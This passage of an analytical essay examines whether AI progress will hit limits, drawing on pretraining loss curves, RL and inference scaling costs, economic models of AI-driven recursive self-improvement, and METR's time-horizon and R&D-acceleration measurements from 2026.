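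| If the floor is | From 0.91 (GPT-4) to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 280× | 46× |
| 0.6 | 560,000× | 1,000,000× |

OpenAI has not published its own exponent, so the individual numbers are only illustrations, but the estimated arrival of the 0.68 level still depends heavily on the floor. At recent growth in effective compute, that level is about a year away if the floor is low, but it could take most of a decade if the floor is 0.6, unless methods improve faster.

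### A sudden drop in 2026

With fixed methods and steadily growing compute, the yearly fall in loss should shrink a little each year, but OpenAI's grew. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

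*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then benefited at once from a fix for those problems, two years of accumulated research, and compute it had been unable to use. This fits OpenAI's account, in which automation by AI played only a smaller part. If this explanation is right, much of the drop was catching up, and extrapolating the steep trend would be a mistake. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), roughly twice the old rate and a quarter of the new one.

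The earlier flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of measurement. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones were 5% longer on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on the old scale, and the improvement would have started earlier. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on scaling, worries that the shape of the whole graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. However, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the measure at least works for another company's model.

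This evidence doesn't establish the exponent. Raschka wants to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released one. Outsiders can see that loss is falling but not how much compute each step took.

### Kaplan's reply: ability without lower loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's data to argue that developers should agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss figures and objected that loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds.

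To show this he needed a measure of ability that works across years. A single benchmark doesn't work, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues instead gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting these numbers to all the known scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

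Anthropic built its internal index by extending Epoch AI's code with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The two scales differ. Claude Fable 5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's public index (uncertainty range 159 to 166) and 170 on Anthropic's. The table uses Anthropic's index and the loss figures reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Anthropic's capability index |
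|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses come from different data in different units, so they can only be compared within one company. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

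Kaplan's figures also show that loss still matters. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the long reasoning of o1, beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss only 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.761 would add about 51 points on its own. Adding the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 200, but it scored 176.4. This estimate is crude, partly because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with their public settings and its own with the best internal ones. The shortfall suggests, though, that the gains from pretraining and RL overlap, or that each further point on the index is harder to gain than the last.

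The second possibility shows that equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability. The index's unit comes from the statistical model, as with IQ, so the step from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of ability as the step from 170 to 180. Notes from the Circus goes further and denies that intelligence is a quantity at all. That seems too strong here, since a single number that predicts scores across dozens of different tests is useful whatever it measures. But a straight line on such an index is poor evidence that ability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

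### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

RL and inference compute raise ability together. RL trains a model to correct its mistakes and try other approaches, and inference compute allows the extra steps this takes. Even simple repetition helps when answers are easy to check. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 460.

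These routes were very cheap at first. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why developers preferred them to larger pretraining runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI, which had about 500,000, would probably have had to commit half of them for three months. Reasoning training gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning and RL.

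Toby Ord argued in 2025 that the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) could not last. He used two OpenAI charts for o1 that plotted accuracy on a mathematics competition against RL compute and against inference compute. Both lines were straight on a logarithmic scale, but the inference line was about twice as steep. Raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord combined this with estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times the training compute, the usual increase between GPT generations. He concluded that matching one generation's improvement through RL alone would take a million times as much RL compute.

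RL could grow that fast for a while only because it started from almost nothing. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to total training compute. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, as it did at some developers by late 2025, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Inference has a different drawback, which is that users pay for reasoning with every answer, while the developer pays for training only once. Ord has since argued that the cost of running AI agents is rising exponentially and that some now cost nearly as much per hour as people.

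The results of 2026 support part of Ord's argument. Developers returned to pretraining, as one would expect if RL had become the more expensive way to gain ability. One of Epoch AI's measures, based on the programming test WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration since reasoning models appeared. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and RL training has not focused on such conditions. This fits the view that RL helps most on the kinds of tasks developers train for and where a model can make many attempts.

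Ord's conclusion that compute would drive less progress has held up less well, because ability kept rising quickly. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's best score rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss stayed flat, and by another 27 points in the 19 months to GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate slowed from about 24 points a year to 17, which is far from a stall. According to 机器之心, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's index. Claude models gained 9.5 points in under half a year, from 169.9 with Fable 5 to 179.4 with Fable 5.2.

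The cost of inference is harder to judge. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023 by one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, and 13-fold by another. At tenfold a year, an ability that needs 100 times as much reasoning as an ordinary answer would cost in two years what an ordinary answer costs today. High costs would then delay the use of a new ability but not prevent it, so AI could take over some kinds of work a few years after it is first shown to be able to do them.

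A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running models is doubling faster than the length of the tasks they can do. A task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much in wages, so if AI costs and task lengths double at the same rate, AI stays just as affordable relative to a human worker. Only costs that grow faster than task lengths would be a sign of the problem Ord describes.

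### Problems that are hard for any computer

A model may also stop improving because no better performance is possible on the task. Some problems have a known solution method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding the best combination of *n* yes-or-no decisions by checking every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. With 10²⁰ steps, a computer can handle 66 decisions. If effective compute grows 180,000-fold over the next five years, as the DeepMind multiplication implies, a computer will be able to handle 83 or 84.

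Many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes or timetables, are what computer scientists call NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that avoids such an explosion in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that people usually solve these problems with good approximations, so the limit matters little for most work. A delivery company, for example, will accept a route 1% longer than the best. Exact answers are sometimes possible too, because real cases have structure that a clever method can use. In 2006, researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points.

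Even the theoretical limits may turn out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the results that AI produced in 2026. Under this hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is false, a faster method exists, though its running time could still grow faster than any polynomial. Problems of this kind don't protect human jobs, because the same mathematical limits apply to people and machines.

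### Experiments that take physical time

Much of what people want from AI depends on physical processes that run at their own speed, such as cells dividing and patients recovering. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* cites as a reminder of such limits.

Suppose a new drug needs two years of laboratory work and eight years of human trials. An AI system that did the laboratory work instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, making the process only 1.25 times as fast. Adding more intelligence to the laboratory step would not shorten the total any further.

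Better judgement can still get more out of the same experiments. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI picked candidates well enough to raise that to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many approved drugs, although each would still take eight years. Human researchers have to wait for the same patients, so the time experiments take limits how fast AI can transform a field like medicine much more than it limits AI's share of the work.

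### Chance, and how close people are to the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", think some important tasks have a different kind of ceiling, which trained people have nearly reached. Their examples are forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, where they attribute much of the error to chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at either task. They consider chess unusual because human limitations there are severe enough for machines to far outperform people.

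The mathematics of forecasting makes it plausible that returns to intelligence shrink. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². No forecaster can reduce the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and a person who says 60% averages 0.22, so superhuman intelligence could improve that person's score by less than 5%.

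The weak point is that "true probability" depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while a system that has read every local newspaper and interviewed a million voters may give the same candidate 90%. The unavoidable part of the score is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second. People may be near the ceiling for the information they can take in, but a system that can take in more has a higher ceiling.

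Small advantages can also be worth a great deal. An investor who is right 51% of the time instead of 50% gains an average of 2 cents on every dollar bet at even odds, and can bet thousands of times a day. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about scores, employers might still have reason to prefer the machine.

People are also bad at judging how close they are to a ceiling. Before 2016, strong Go players commonly guessed that they would need a head start of only three or four stones against a perfect opponent. After DeepMind's programs beat the best of them, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that no human had come near the truth of the game. The self-taught AlphaZero later surpassed human players at chess, shogi and Go. Today's best chess programs are rated about 750 points above the best people. By the standard rating formula, a human champion could expect to score about one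 point in 76 games against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess result, so the dispute is about how many jobs resemble chess. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and they can be simulated perfectly. Mathematics has a similarly clear test of success but no fixed set of moves, and AI has now gone beyond what mathematicians had managed on several open problems. Such results now extend well beyond games, but not yet to work where success depends on other people's choices, which includes much of management, politics and teaching.

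A last possible limit is the training data. A model trained to predict human text learns the concepts people already have, and perhaps it can only recombine them, a limit one might call an abstraction barrier. AlphaZero is evidence against such a barrier because it found strategies that human players had not taught it. So are the new mathematical constructions that Genewein and colleagues describe as lying beyond the systems' training data. But a proof can be new without introducing an idea on the scale of calculus or natural selection, and no AI system has yet produced an idea on that scale. Very few people have either, so even a firm barrier at that level would leave almost all human work within AI's reach.

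## Whether AI that does AI research can lift the limits

An AI company has to buy its chips and much of its data, but it develops most of its methods itself. AI systems now do part of that work, and if they did most of it, a company could in principle keep improving its models on the chips it already owns.

Suppose those chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find a method that halves the compute needed to run a researcher of the same ability. The company can now run 20,000 of them on the same chips, or a smaller number of better ones. The bigger workforce then looks for the next halving. If it finds that one sooner than the first, progress speeds up without any new chips. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965 and thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.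 Cunningham and colleagues quote him but disagree, because each halving may be harder to find than the last.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as in the early 1970s. The economists found that steady progress in farming and medicine also took more and more research.

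The chip numbers are less discouraging for the loop than they first appear, though people often cite this finding against it. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled some 20 times in about 40 years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of density. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

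People designed chips, and the number of designers grew slowly. Denser chips did not add designers, so progress in chips did not accelerate on its own. AI research could be different, because better software directly increases the number of AI researchers that a company can run.

### The value of r that matters

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles research effort. But the next doubling is harder, and keeping the old pace takes 2^(1/*r*) times the effort. The growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2 / 2^(1/*r*), or 2^(1 − 1/*r*), with every doubling of efficiency.

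The table starts from threefold growth a year, at which the first doubling takes 7.6 months.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Growth rate is multiplied, per doubling, by | Time for efficiency to rise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 650 years |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 16 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 years |

At *r* = 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 26 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the growth before then. Real teams also duplicate each other's work, which makes growth speed up or slow down more gradually, but the dividing line between the two stays at *r* = 1.

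Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of that line. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, as have the staff and chips that developers use for research. But the same paper lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining in small runs, to tenfold, for all stages of training together. With the same growth in research inputs, these would put *r* anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 model of the loop, with 1.2 as the middle value. The evidence on *r* alone therefore doesn't show whether the loop would fade or run away.

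### Experiments need chips too

All these estimates come from years when developers added people and chips together. When AI does the research, only the number of researchers grows. AI researchers still have to test new ideas by training models, and 10,000 extra researchers would have to share the same chips. In 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that never reached a product, and 10% went to final training runs.

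How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. The table shows how much total research effort rises when the number of researchers grows but experimental compute stays fixed. It uses a standard economic formula and assumes that researchers account for a third of the research budget, roughly their share in one study of the cost of training frontier models.

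| Elasticity of substitution | 10× the researchers | 1,000× the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 0.8 | 1.9× | 3.6× | 5.1× |
| 1 | 2.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 2 | 3.0× | 126× | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make the work only 50% faster. At an elasticity of exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but doubling the researchers raises effort only by a factor of 2^(1/3), so the loop needs returns (*r*) above 3 instead of 1.

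The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity produced two conflicting estimates. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and chips as the relative price of the two changed. When they counted all research compute alike, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let the loop run. When they measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could run, the estimate was about zero, which would stop the loop almost at once. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

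The dispute is largely about how big an experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed ability, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, and the condition goes back to *r* > 1. If they have to test at the size of the newest model, greater efficiency doesn't allow more experiments. The work of Gundlach and colleagues supports the second view, because the most valuable improvements of the past decade showed their full benefit only in large runs.

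One reply, in an appendix to Cunningham's paper, is that developers may have found methods that suit huge runs because they were planning huge runs. With compute fixed, they would have had reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Nobody can check this from the historical record, since leading developers' compute has never stopped growing.

Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models' choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That lead is modest, but skipping wasteful experiments frees chips for other ones.

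A survey asked 101 people in OpenAI's research division what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. If the two losses hurt equally and the elasticity is 1, compute accounts for about 59% of research output and people for 41%. The agents would then raise output by only about 23%, and the loop would need an *r* above 2.4. These figures are only a rough guide because the survey question was hypothetical.

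### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into one test of whether the loop sustains itself. Doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. If *r* is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

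For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think the gain from each point is rising.

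However, the conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If all stages of training together became ten times as efficient each year, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the measured 9%. But a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, which is one of several inputs.

As another check, the same paper cites estimates that one more point on the index is worth as much as 15–30% more copies of the same AI. The extra point raises research effort by that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For one point to raise research effort by 15%, that share would have to be at least half. Developers do not publish the share, but it is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

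### Fast progress without a runaway loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same loop with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how much a gain in ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and other bottlenecks, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the simple loop above, where nothing is lost to bottlenecks, the number equals *r*.

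In this model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a company can improve its AI very fast while the loop stays below the threshold. The loop can also cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because amplification is slow at first. Fast benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence of whether the loop has crossed it. It would be better to measure whether the same gain in ability adds more to research productivity in each successive generation.

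The length of the development cycle limits the speed of progress, because a gain helps only once it is built into a working successor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress takes at least about ten months to double, however many researchers the company runs. With a two-month cycle, it could double every three and a half months. Anthropic may already be working at something like that pace. It finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though the article does not establish how much each one contributed to the next.

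A runaway loop can also stop sustaining itself. In Burtsev's example, progress gets harder as the current research approach nears its ceiling, in inverse proportion to the distance left. A loop that starts with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a constant gain drops to 1 a third of the way to that ceiling. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling, so this is not a prediction of a final limit.

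Burtsev's last result covers several companies together, since improvements spread between them through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. The industry could then have a runaway loop that would not show up in any single company's data.

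### What OpenAI's agents do

The equations assume that AI systems can do research, so it matters how much research they do now. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to give the agents.

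| Type of task | Share that agents complete unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

If a researcher's work consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks and the agents' successes took no human time, the other 54% would still limit the speed-up to 1.85 times. Checking the agents' work lowers that limit. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many possible bottlenecks.

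AI has so far contributed least to the ideas in AI research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on the later stages of training still credited people with all the main ideas.

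### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence on the loop so far. It is based on internal data that outsiders don't normally see, which Anthropic let METR examine from August to October 2026.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

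METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains, estimating in informal polls in October that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. Taken literally, a 12-fold gain could put the loop above or below Cunningham's threshold of 15% per point, depending on how far the newest internal model is ahead of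 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it were only 16 points ahead, like Opus 4.8, each point would raise productivity by about 17%. If it were 25 points ahead, each would raise it by about 10%. These percentages are averages, and the most recent points may raise productivity by more. The larger lead seems more likely, since the scores reported by 机器之心 put Claude Fable 5.2 about 39 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though on Anthropic's own index, which has a different scale.

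Estimates based on code output vary similarly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that each researcher's productivity more than doubled, if the code is as good as before. For example, if coding is a third of the work and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, or two. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

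The measured speed-up depends on which models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the industry since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, so the doubling estimated for Anthropic does not yet extend across the field.

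METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. This weakens the compute objection, at least for the near future. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement about them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by AP, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

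The index is weighted towards tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. thezvi reads the report as a sign that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away. Burtsev's model is a reason for caution about that extrapolation. Giving a research staff good coding agents for the first time would speed up progress once, and after a single year that one-time gain would look much like the start of a runaway loop.

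### Which limits the loop could reach

If the loop does start, it will probably work best on the parts of AI development that a program can score. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making existing models run faster than with inventing new network designs, because a speed gain is easy to verify. They call the likely result a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each take half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI agents cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency roughly doubles, and any large gain after that has to come from the other process.

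The loop could produce abilities that are just as uneven. Research on algorithms needs strong programming and mathematics, and a company could rapidly improve its models at both without making them much better at managing people or treating patients. A narrow system might still discover a way of learning that needs far less data, which would help with everything else. Without such a discovery, the loop does little to ease the shortage of good graders for work that has no checkable answer.

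AI that does AI research could increase the supply of chips, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips to train the next models. This second loop already operates within individual companies and can supply the extra compute that experiments need. It is slower, though, because a new chip factory takes four to five years to build and communities can refuse a data centre. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

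## Why it is hard to predict where growth stops

Chips, text, reliable graders and new ideas could each run short at a different time, and a gain in one can hide a shortage of another. Plotting only AI's abilities over the years and waiting for growth to slow works badly, because growth that is heading for a ceiling looks almost the same as growth without one until it is well on its way there.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

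Growth that meets a ceiling often follows an S-curve, also called a logistic curve. It rises exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. If *E* is the value that purely exponential growth would have reached by some date and *K* is the ceiling, the S-curve's value on that date is

*x* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*)

While *E* is small compared with *K*, the two curves nearly coincide. The percentage by which *x* falls below *E* always equals the percentage of the ceiling *K* that *x* has reached. When *E* is a ninth of *K*, for example, *x* is a tenth of *K* and 10% below *E*. For *x* to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, *E* has to grow ninefold, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doublings.

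The evaluators at METR measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much warning of a plateau there would be if growth at that pace followed an S-curve.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doublings until half the ceiling | Time until half the ceiling |
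|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 24 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 15 months |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 11 months |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 | 6 months |

The best public models can now do tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If their progress follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, exponential growth without that ceiling would have put them at 30 hours today, only three hours more. In 11 months, the S-curve would reach 135 hours and the exponential 270. After another 11 months, the S-curve would reach six weeks of full-time work and the exponential more than a year.

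### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour in early 2025.

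To measure it, METR pays programmers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success *p* to the task length *t*:

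log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%. For example, a model that solves 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. A model's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

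The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not models, which usually finish several times faster. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time for the same task.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that a program cannot score. Time horizons kept growing exponentially on the longer tasks with checkable answers, but models did less well on the others. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

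### How uncertain the measurements are

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, whereas an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling differs from an exponential by a factor of only 1.1. If every measurement were that noisy and the errors were independent, detecting the difference would take about 150 models.

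METR's time horizon estimates share some of their errors because every model attempts the same tasks, so the trend is better established than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the estimates, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

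Even that is too coarse to reveal an early slowdown. When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened by only 11%, from 3.6 months to 4.0. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that nobody outside METR can test for. Those people would finish faster, so the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does.

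The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR researcher, concludes that it is the largest source of uncertainty, because only about 230 tasks cover the whole range of lengths.

Multiplying a task's length by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. METR assumed that it does, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the difficulty of each task length from METR's data. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon was in this easier range, so some of the growth that followed looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was.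 Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Why the tests run out

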